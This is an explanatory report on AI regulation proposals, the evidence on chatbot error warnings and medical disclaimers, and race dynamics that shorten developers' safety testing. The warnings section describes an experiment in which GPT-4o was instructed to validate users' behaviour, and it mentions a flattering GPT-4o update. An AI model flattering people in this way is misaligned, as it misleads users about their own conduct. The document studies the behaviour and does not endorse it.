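In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay any that posed a catastrophic risk. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The catastrophic risks in the proposal were biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up its own development.

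That month US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would also bring in outside auditors. The director of a federal AI centre would license "independent verification organizations" to audit large developers, as DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains. In return for this and other rules, the bill would bar states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

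Politico then obtained a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. It set a much higher bar for blocking a model than the company's public proposal had seemed to. Under the terms summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, which left out the fourth risk on Anthropic's June list. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. According to BagheeraAltered's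 *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026), a federal judge would make the final decision.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another bill from Obernolte and Trahan, and argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. The June export controls suggest how this could happen, because the government imposed them simply by issuing an order. If the new test became the only way to block a model, the government would have to persuade a judge that disaster was imminent.

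The word "imminent" is the main problem with the draft. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April because criminals might misuse it. No particular attack was about to happen, and a court could reasonably have found that the risk was foreseeable but not imminent. A law that applied only to imminent risks would probably not have required the precaution that Anthropic now cites as proof of its responsibility. A company that lost its newest product for nearly three weeks over what it saw as a minor bypass has good reason to want a judge involved, but the judge could apply a lower standard than imminence.

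Anthropic said it would revise the bill after safety advocates reacted angrily, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, explained that the draft put the June ideas into legal language and left out some things the company would eventually like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, still objected, arguing that a company that circulates a bill shows legislators what it would accept, even if it would prefer something stronger.

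Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulators or an international standards body, rather than companies, sort every AI system into one of three tiers. Anyone could use and download a system in the learning tier, even anonymously. In the exploration tier, for research and business, users would have to identify themselves as the systems became more capable. Only vetted organisations could use frontier systems, and nobody could download them.

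A regulator would score each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest score decides the tier:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>capability</sub>, *T*<sub>autonomy</sub>, *T*<sub>field</sub>, *T*<sub>purpose and safety</sub>)

A developer could not get a powerful model into the open tier by calling it a homework helper, because a capability score of 3 would outweigh a purpose score of 1. The regulator would then cap how widely the developer could offer the system, tightening the cap as capability, autonomy or the stakes rose and loosening it as the developer demonstrated safety. Toh and Jain specify the direction of each effect but not its size, so the regulator would have the difficult task of deciding how much each factor should change the cap.

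Under the rule of the highest score, the public could also lose Fable 5, which shares an underlying model with Mythos 5. That model is plainly at the frontier, so if the regulator scored it, the public would lose both products. If the regulator scored Fable 5 with its classifiers running, the public might keep Fable 5, but the regulator would then have to judge how well the classifiers resist attack, which Anthropic and the US government disagreed about in June. Scoring autonomy would also move systems that work for long periods with delegated authority towards the top tier, even if they were otherwise unremarkable, and many programmers already use such agents every day.

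### The case against an outside gatekeeper

Regulators may be too slow. Toh and Jain themselves call thresholds set by statute "slow and coarse", and note that training compute becomes a worse guide to capability as developers train more efficiently. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos in the six months to October. An agency that took four months to review each one would have been examining models that Anthropic had already replaced, while the public went without the improvements and defenders went without the newest tools.

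An agency can also end up serving the companies it regulates. It needs people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the developers or might want to. Fazl Barez, who called for independent oversight after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, told the Science Media Centre that someone still has to work out how to use outside evaluators "without these companies just capturing regulation for their benefit". Anthropic's draft shows one way this could happen. A developer that pays its evaluator may not tie the fee to the verdict, but unless the law prevents it, the developer can hire a more agreeable evaluator the next year.

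Approval could also protect the largest companies from competition. A $5 million evaluation would take 1% of a year's revenue from a company that brings in $500 million, but half from one that brings in $10 million. Anthropic's June proposal avoids most of this problem by exempting smaller developers, at the risk of missing one that builds something dangerous cheaply. Toh and Jain concede that their limits on access would concentrate capability in fewer hands. But publishing every model's parameters would not necessarily spread it. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, points out in a foreword to Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues' *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) that people may still lack the data, computers and expertise to run an openly licensed system.

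These arguments are strong against a licence that a developer must wait for indefinitely, but weaker against a time-limited power to delay release. An agency could have a fixed period, perhaps the 30 days that the executive order already suggests, to examine a model and its safeguards. After that, the developer could release the model unless the agency had published its reasons for objecting, which the developer could challenge in court. The agency could choose the evaluators itself and pay them from a levy on the companies, so that no developer could pick a lenient one. None of this would stop a developer in another country from releasing a similar model, and Toh and Jain accept that their tiers would not either. But for a model like Mythos Preview, even a temporary delay of a few months may be worthwhile because it would give defenders time to repair their software.

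## Whether warnings change what users do

Neither the main AI laws nor the companies' release procedures limit how often a chatbot may be wrong, so users largely have to guard against its errors themselves. Developers remind them to do so with a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Adding this reminder takes almost no effort, and everyone can see it from the first day of a public demo. The Galactica team put four disclaimers about hallucination on its demo, but the demo closed before anyone tested whether the disclaimers made visitors more careful. Researchers have since tested other warnings and found mostly small effects.

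### What a warning has to achieve

When a chatbot gives someone the wrong deadline for appealing a tax bill, a warning below the answer helps only if the person notices it, doubts this particular answer, looks up the date, and uses the correct one. Someone may see the warning every day and agree that chatbots make mistakes without doubting the date they have just read. If half of the users who reached each of these four steps completed it, only one in sixteen would avoid the error.

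*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies and distinguishes between scepticism, verification and reliance, and between trying to verify an answer and succeeding. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, meaning whether the answer affected what people decided, but few measured whether people had become sceptical or had checked anything. As a result, when a warning fails, researchers often can't tell at which stage. Of the interventions reviewed, general warnings that errors are possible are among the easiest to deploy, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects.

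A warning adds less if people already check a chatbot's answers, and most say they do. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified answers, but only 14 said they always did. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), users described checking as a habit they kept up even with a chatbot they trusted, and they often gave faulty calculations and invented references as reasons.

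Records of people's behaviour show that they check less than these accounts suggest. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional chatbot, some of which came with links. Participants opened a link in only about a quarter of the tasks that offered one, and 189 of them never opened any. In an earlier study by the same team, the rate was 64% among 16 people who thought aloud in front of a researcher while they worked. People seem to be considerably more careful when they know somebody is watching than when they are at home, so laboratory results may overstate both how careful users are and how well warnings work.

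### Experiments with general warnings

One large experiment concerned flattery rather than factual error. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The mildest said "This chatbot is AI, not human." Another warned that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the most severe added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

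The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot, their belief that it was objective and their wish to use it again. The largest of these effects was 0.18 standard deviations, which puts the average warned participant at about the 43rd percentile of the unwarned group. But no banner reliably made people less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends.

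The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The explicit warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not far below some of the effects on trust. Neither reduction was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the margins of error extend to about 0.2, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had decided beforehand would be a worthwhile effect. The evidence on making amends is firmer, because the results for the most severe banner rule out a benefit of that size. The warnings seem to have done little, and any effect on people's conclusions was too small to detect with about 650 people in each group.

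Warnings about factual errors might work better, because users can look up a tax deadline but not whether they were unkind to their sister. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a line such as "may make mistakes" has the same weakness, but do not answer the question.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a warning with almost exactly that wording on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two possible diagnoses for each. After each choice, the researchers showed an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it.

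This is weaker evidence against warnings than the title implies. The students were already reluctant to take ChatGPT's advice, giving it about half the weight people typically give advice in such experiments, so the warning had little room to reduce it further. The margin of error is also wide enough that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of a student changing their diagnosis. And the cases were deliberately ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so a student who switched was not necessarily making a mistake. Among students who kept their diagnosis, those who had seen the warning were somewhat more likely to explain why they disagreed (60% against 51%). That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, the warning may have made some of them think a little harder.

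A plain disclaimer did better in an experiment reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025). The researchers recruited 400 people online to answer two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had arranged for about half of the advice to be wrong. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

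On the logic questions, people who disagreed with the advice and saw no reminder switched to it 66% of the time when it was right and 56% of the time when it was wrong. With the reminder, the figures were 71% and 44%. Bo and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to measure how well people tell good advice from bad, with 1 meaning that they can't tell at all. The reminder raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62, so it made people more selective and not just more suspicious, as a warning should. It did not clearly improve the ratio in the jar task, and it did not significantly improve the accuracy of final answers in either task.

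The researchers also tested two aids more elaborate than the disclaimer. One highlighted words the model was unsure of, and the other left out the final answer so that people had to work it out from the reasoning. Both helped people reject bad advice on the logic questions, but these people also seemed to accept less of the good advice. Blanchard and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that such measures generally fail to improve reliance. That is true of the three measures taken together, although the disclaimer did better than the other two.

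The result still needs repeating. It was only just statistically significant, and the researchers made 36 such comparisons, of which about two would be significant by chance if nothing worked. The participants had also already thought about the question and could earn a bonus for a correct answer. Someone who asks a chatbot because they have no idea of the answer has nothing to compare its response with. The disclaimer told people to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked them not to consult anything else, so it can only have worked by making them think again. Bo and colleagues also expect the effect to fade as users learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer.

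Some people may even find a warning reassuring. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI, some with disclaimers. One participant wrote that the disclaimer increased their confidence in the AI because it seemed aware of its limitations. This is plausible, since we often trust people more when they admit what they don't know. But the study is small, and one of its measures is hard to interpret. Even when there was no disclaimer, participants rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5 on average. The highest average was 3.40, for a bold disclaimer at the end, and the placement of the disclaimer made no significant difference. A larger study should test whether warnings can reassure people, since this one can't show how common the reaction is.

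Two experiments on other kinds of text also found that warnings changed people's attitudes more than their conclusions. Blanchard and colleagues describe one by Spearing and colleagues (2025), in which a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of a specific piece of AI-written misinformation. For *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article about a universal basic income. Adding a note that ChatGPT had generated the article reduced its perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and made people less interested in the policy, but did not change their support for the policy.

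Lower trust is not always better. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted the chatbot more did worse when its answer was wrong but better when it was right. If a chatbot is usually right, a warning that makes people equally suspicious of all its answers may do more harm than good.

### What helps more

A link to a source makes an answer easier to check and may encourage some people to check it. In their experiment, Kim and colleagues varied whether the chatbot's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links. They recorded how often participants submitted the same answer as the chatbot.

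| What came with the chatbot's answer | Agreed when it was correct | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links on their own increased agreement with correct answers and reduced it by ten percentage points for wrong ones. Explanations increased agreement with both. This is awkward for developers, because chatbots explain their answers by default and users like it. Participants rated answers with explanations as much better justified, whether or not they were correct. (People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

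Even links did not help very much, although they were genuine and mostly accurate. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the links. Links in real chatbots are often less reliable, and some participants found an answer more credible simply because it had links. A made-up reference, like those Galactica produced, could therefore be more harmful than no reference at all.

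Visible contradictions may also make people more skeptical of a chatbot's answers. One answer in the experiment stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of roughly 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. However, only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not assigned them at random, so people may have found those three questions easier. Developers could use software to find contradictions and point them out to users, though this would miss wrong answers with consistent explanations.

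Telling users where a system tends to fail looks more promising than telling them only that it can fail. Blanchard and colleagues consider the evidence for this approach promising but limited. They report that Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) found in three different kinds of task that such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. A warning such as "This chatbot often gets appeal deadlines wrong" would tell the taxpayer what to look up. To write such a warning, a developer has to know its model's weaknesses, and it has to update the warning with each new model.

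Another option is to show how confident the system is in each answer. Warren and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, tested several factuality indicators on 5,151 Americans. Each participant saw one invented conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some versions showed a confidence label or percentage, some showed sources, and some showed neither. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and these effects disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct.

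That disappearance is a minor limitation, since people don't need a forecast after the event. A more serious one is that the experiment measured people's impressions, not whether they checked anything. In interviews for the same project, participants disagreed about what a confidence score meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. People who read a score this way could check less, which would be dangerous if the system was confident but wrong.

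Warning labels do work in at least one neighbouring field, fact-checking. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Martel and Rand (2024), who found that fact-checkers' labels reduce belief in false content and the sharing of it, even among people who distrust fact-checkers. But a fact-checker labels a particular claim after finding it false. The warning under a chatbot's text box appears with every answer, true or false, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to doubt. The chatbot equivalent of a fact-checker's label would be a program that checks each reference or date and marks those it can't confirm.

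Training users more thoroughly may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those given a version with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given one without. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. But if physicians with 20 hours of training are still misled by errors in their own subject, a one-sentence warning is unlikely to protect their patients.

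### The reported fall in medical disclaimers

Chatbots can also put a warning in the answer itself. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, reported that such disclaimers had almost disappeared from medical answers. They asked models released between 2022 and 2025 the same 500 medical questions, three times each. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 models, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

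The years in these figures are when the models were released; the team tested them all in early 2025. Only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, represents 2022. Under the team's narrow definition, an answer counted only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. An answer that only said "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count.

The paper's figures for medical images are also inconsistent. It reports that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But one of the four models from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, included a disclaimer in about 27% of its answers about mammograms, 69% about chest X-rays and 26% about skin photographs. Even if the other three models had included none, the average would be about 10%.

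Warnings appear much more common when the definition includes advice to see a professional. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025 and counted both disclaimers and such advice. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the patient should consult a professional. Both teams tested Grok 3. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in its answers, while Reis and colleagues found that 89% of them told the patient to see a professional, sometimes urgently.

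Later counts also vary widely. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, from August 2026, found health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions about back pain but only 28% of answers involving images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, from June 2026, counted explicit statements that the model could not give medical advice or diagnoses, which is close to the narrow definition. It found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, 76.8% of Gemini's and 60.0% of Claude's. Yet Sharma and colleagues had found almost none when later versions of GPT-4o answered questions about images. The results evidently depend heavily on the exact question and how researchers access the model.

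Newer models probably became less likely to say they are not doctors when asked the sort of question Sharma and colleagues used, but the counts do not show that chatbots have stopped referring people to doctors. A referral is probably more useful than a disclaimer because it tells the patient what to do. Reis and colleagues found that all four models gave more urgent advice in more urgent cases, so the wording carried some information about urgency. None of these studies followed patients to see whether they took the advice.

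### How much extra checking can achieve

An invented example shows what a successful warning would be worth. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers, 10% of them wrong, and users who check a wrong answer discover the error 70% of the time. If *N* is the number of answers, *e* the error rate, *c* the share that users check and *q* the share of errors that a check reveals, the number of undetected errors is

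*N* × *e* × (1 − *c* × *q*)

With no warning, users check 20% of answers and miss 8,600 of the 10,000 errors. A very good warning raises checking to 30% and reduces missed errors to 7,900. If the developer instead halves the error rate and users still check 20% of answers, they miss 4,300.

| | Wrong answers | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users check 20% of answers | 10,000 | 1,400 | 8,600 |
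| A warning raises checking to 30% | 10,000 | 2,100 | 7,900 |
| Error rate halved, users check 20% | 5,000 | 700 | 4,300 |
| Error rate halved, nobody checks | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Users check only the 20% of answers that the chatbot marks as doubtful | 10,000 | 3,500 | 6,500 |

A warning would have to persuade users to check about 81% of answers to do as well as halving the error rate. A more reliable chatbot may make people complacent, but the table shows that even if they stopped checking altogether, they would miss 5,000 errors, far fewer than with the warning.

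Checking probably reveals fewer than the assumed 70% of errors. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 37% of participants reached the right answer after opening a link. If checking revealed errors at the same rate, the warning would prevent 370 errors instead of 700.

Checking also takes time. The warning leads to 10,000 extra checks and catches 700 extra errors, or about one for every 14 checks. At two minutes a check, that is almost half an hour for each error caught. This may be worthwhile for a drug dose but not for a pub quiz, so people who ignore a general warning are not always being careless. The warning could also make users reject correct answers. If they rejected 1% of the 90,000 correct answers, they would lose 900, which is more than the 700 extra errors caught.

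The last row of the table shows what would happen if the chatbot could mark 20,000 answers that contain half of all the errors, and users checked only those. They would do no more checking than they did without a warning, but would miss 2,100 fewer errors. This is the main advantage of specific warnings, and it depends on whether the chatbot can predict its errors to some degree and whether users pay attention to the marks.

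A general warning can still be useful, and a developer can add one in an afternoon, whereas nobody knows how to halve a model's error rate on demand. Better answers also don't always lead to better decisions. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bean and colleagues (2026) with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. Some participants used a language model, while a control group used whatever resources they normally would. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Still, the example suggests that a developer shouldn't treat a warning as a substitute for reducing errors.

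### A field experiment that would settle the question

Almost all the evidence comes from paid study participants who used a chatbot for a few minutes. Blanchard and colleagues note that field studies are rare. Developers could run one fairly easily, since they already use A/B tests to compare versions of their products. But they would have to measure something other than satisfaction, because in one experiment described in the review, people preferred searching with a language model even when it led them to worse decisions.

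A developer and a few universities could randomly divide student volunteers into three groups for six months. One group would see no warning, another would see the usual general warning, and the third would see a specific notice next to any reference that a program could not find in a library catalogue. The chatbot would make enough errors of its own that nobody would need to plant any. Independent librarians, who would not know which group a student was in, would then check a random sample of the chatbot's references and record whether each one existed and whether the student had used it in submitted work.

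The researchers could also measure each step separately. They could ask some students what the notice said and how likely they thought a given reference was to be false. With the students' permission, they could record whether the students searched for the reference before using it. They should not tell participants beforehand that the study is about errors, because people who know this will check more. They should explain this afterwards and correct any invented references before they affect a student's marks.

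The study would not have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement in the example, from users missing 86% of errors to missing 79%, the researchers would need about 460 invented references in each group. If one reference in ten were invented, the librarians would have to examine about 4,600 references per group, and somewhat more because each student would contribute several references.

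The main result would be the share of invented references that reached submitted work in each group. If that share was about the same with the general warning as with no warning, developers should stop counting the general warning as a safeguard. The researchers should also compare the first month with the last. If the warning worked at first but later stopped working, developers might do better to show it only when an answer is especially doubtful than to keep it permanently under the text box.

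## Whether competition shortens testing

Finding and fixing a model's errors takes time, and a common worry is that developers give up some of this time because a rival may launch first. A simple theoretical argument and plenty of testimony from people inside the companies support this worry, but the companies have published few of the records that would show how much testing they have cut.

### The race argument

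Suppose two companies, A and B, are each about to launch a chatbot. Each can test it fully or rush it out. The invented numbers in the table stand for everything a company gains from the launch, including revenue and reputation. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B tests fully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A rushes** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If company B tests, company A gets 6 by testing and 8 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by testing and 3 by rushing. So A gains 2 by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both companies therefore rush and get 3, although each would have got 6 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if nobody at either company is careless or thinks testing is useless.

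Now suppose that rushing costs a company 3, perhaps in fines, lost customers or damages. Rushing then earns A 5 if B tests and 0 if B rushes, which is 1 less than testing earns in each case. Any cost above 2 makes testing the better choice. But A decides based on the cost it expects. If a rushed launch has a 5% chance of leading to a penalty of 30, the expected cost is 1.5, so A will still rush.

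Developers also launch new models every few months, which gives A another reason to be careful. Suppose each company tests until the other rushes a launch, and then rushes every launch after that. By rushing now, A gains 2 once and then loses 3 at every later launch. If A values each launch at a fraction *d* of the one before, those losses add up to 3*d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least 2 whenever *d* is 0.4 or more. So a company that cares even moderately about its future should test. But this only works if each company can tell whether the other has tested, and usually it can't.

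### What the argument assumes

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a more general version, in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

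Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has only made a disaster more likely, at a cost of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

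*s* = μ/(*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and the maximum enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, they both take full precautions.

If the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind has little room for caution. However, a later review of several race models, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), describes one in which hidden capabilities make it harder for companies to keep holding back. A company that doesn't know how close its rivals are will find it hard to trust an agreement to go slowly.

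Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race with a finish line and a disaster that hurts everyone, and a chatbot launch has neither. A company that launches second can still win customers, and a chatbot that invents a court case mainly embarrasses its developer. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then all at OpenAI, acknowledge that being first may not be an advantage, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and knows more about the market. They also point out that AI development may be a permanent race to stay ahead, in which companies would still have a reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small. To study a pessimistic case, the three assume that companies care only about profit, which they don't find plausible.

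Askell and colleagues list five factors that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety, and four of them correspond to numbers in the table. Cooperation is easier if both companies gain a lot when both test (the 6), if a careful company loses little when its rival rushes (the 1), if a company gains little by rushing alone (the 8), and if both suffer when both rush (the 3). The fifth factor is trust, which makes no difference in this table because a company does better by rushing even if its rival is certain to test. Trust would matter if rushing alone earned 5 instead of 8. A would then prefer to test if B tested and to rush if B rushed, so A would expect to do better by testing if it thought B was more than two-thirds likely to test.

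*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two equally matched firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. Both firms pause when their technology is only a little ahead of what is safe, and race when it is far ahead, presumably because safety research would take too long to catch up. If this is right, an agreement to slow down is easier to reach early, while the gap is still small.

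Competition can even increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a model in which several firms build products on one company's language model. Competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, since customers can go elsewhere. The company that supplies the language model may invest too little, because others receive part of the benefit. The increase in safety spending depends on customers being able to recognise a safer product, and Askell and colleagues doubt that most buyers of AI can.

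In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play rival developers, who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, an unsafe choice always earned more in that round but added to a risk that counted against the player later. The player who had made more progress by the end won a prize of 100. People chose unsafe development more often when they had fallen behind. Neither the level of risk nor the players' general willingness to take risks had the effect that the researchers had predicted. The result suggests that companies are most likely to cut testing when they think they are losing, though a laboratory game may not reflect how companies make decisions.

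### Reports of rushed launches

In early 2023, Google thought it was losing to its competitors. ChatGPT had been open to the public for about two months. On 6 February, the day before Microsoft presented the new Bing, Google announced a chatbot called Bard. An advertisement showed Bard wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with taking the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. This mistake is the best-documented part of the episode because anyone could check it. CNBC reported that employees had called the announcement "rushed" and "botched" on an internal message board.

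Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, through a waiting list in the United States and Britain. In April, Bloomberg published an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees. One employee had written to colleagues in February that Bard was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Another had found that it gave dangerous advice about landing a plane and scuba diving. According to Bloomberg, members of the team that reviewed AI risks concluded that Bard was not ready, and their manager, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with warnings.

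The documents make this evidence stronger than recollections alone. But they mainly concern a review that Google completed and then overruled. Another month of testing would have made little difference if the company was willing to launch regardless of what the reviewers found. Competition can weaken testing in this way without shortening it. OpenAI made a similar choice with the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, when it put user ratings ahead of its testers' unease, though in its account it did not blame a rival.

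The evidence about the original GPT-4o concerns testing time more directly. OpenAI presented the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the *Washington Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic dangers into a single week to meet the launch date. One source said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, confirmed that the schedule had been tight but said the team had finished the tests. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

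This account is more convincing than most anonymous complaints, because someone who defended the testing agreed about how long it took. The account and OpenAI's statement to the OECD that outside testers worked on the model for several months can both be true. The single week was for a particular set of tests by the company's own staff. According to OpenAI's system card, the outside testers continued until late June, after the launch.

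In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its newest models from months to days. The newspaper's sources, eight people familiar with the testing, blamed competitive pressure. One had been given six months to test GPT-4 and said that some dangerous abilities had not emerged until two months into testing. Some testers of the upcoming model, o3, had less than a week. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

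The evaluator METR partly supported the report under its own name. When OpenAI released o3 a few days later, METR wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time. GPT-4 had received more than six months of safety work. Some testing periods therefore probably became much shorter between 2023 and 2025. The cause is less certain. Competition had increased, but OpenAI was also releasing more models, some of which differed less from their predecessors. Many automated tests can also run in a night.

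### Safety policies that refer to rivals

Companies' own policies are better evidence that they consider what rivals do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed and publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements. It must also judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

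A similar clause in Anthropic's 2024 policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* also said that Google's adoption of its measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. These clauses cover safeguards rather than the length of testing, so they would not explain why a company spent one week looking for errors instead of four.

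A clause like this resembles the strategy in the repeated race where each company keeps testing as long as the other does. It makes promising to be careful less risky, since the company knows it won't be stuck with the payoff of 1 if its rival rushes. But the company has to judge its rival's safeguards from outside. If A wrongly decides that B has become careless and relaxes its own rules, B may do the same with better reason. Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams could reach a dangerous result through many such small reductions. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than the rival would prevent this if both companies followed it honestly, because they can't both be the more protective one.

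In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* not to train or release models beyond certain levels of capability without the required safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that such promises no longer made sense when competitors were racing ahead. This is the clearest evidence so far that competition changes what a developer will commit to, because a named executive was explaining his own company's decision. It does not show that Anthropic then tested any model for less time.

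### Delays in autumn 2026

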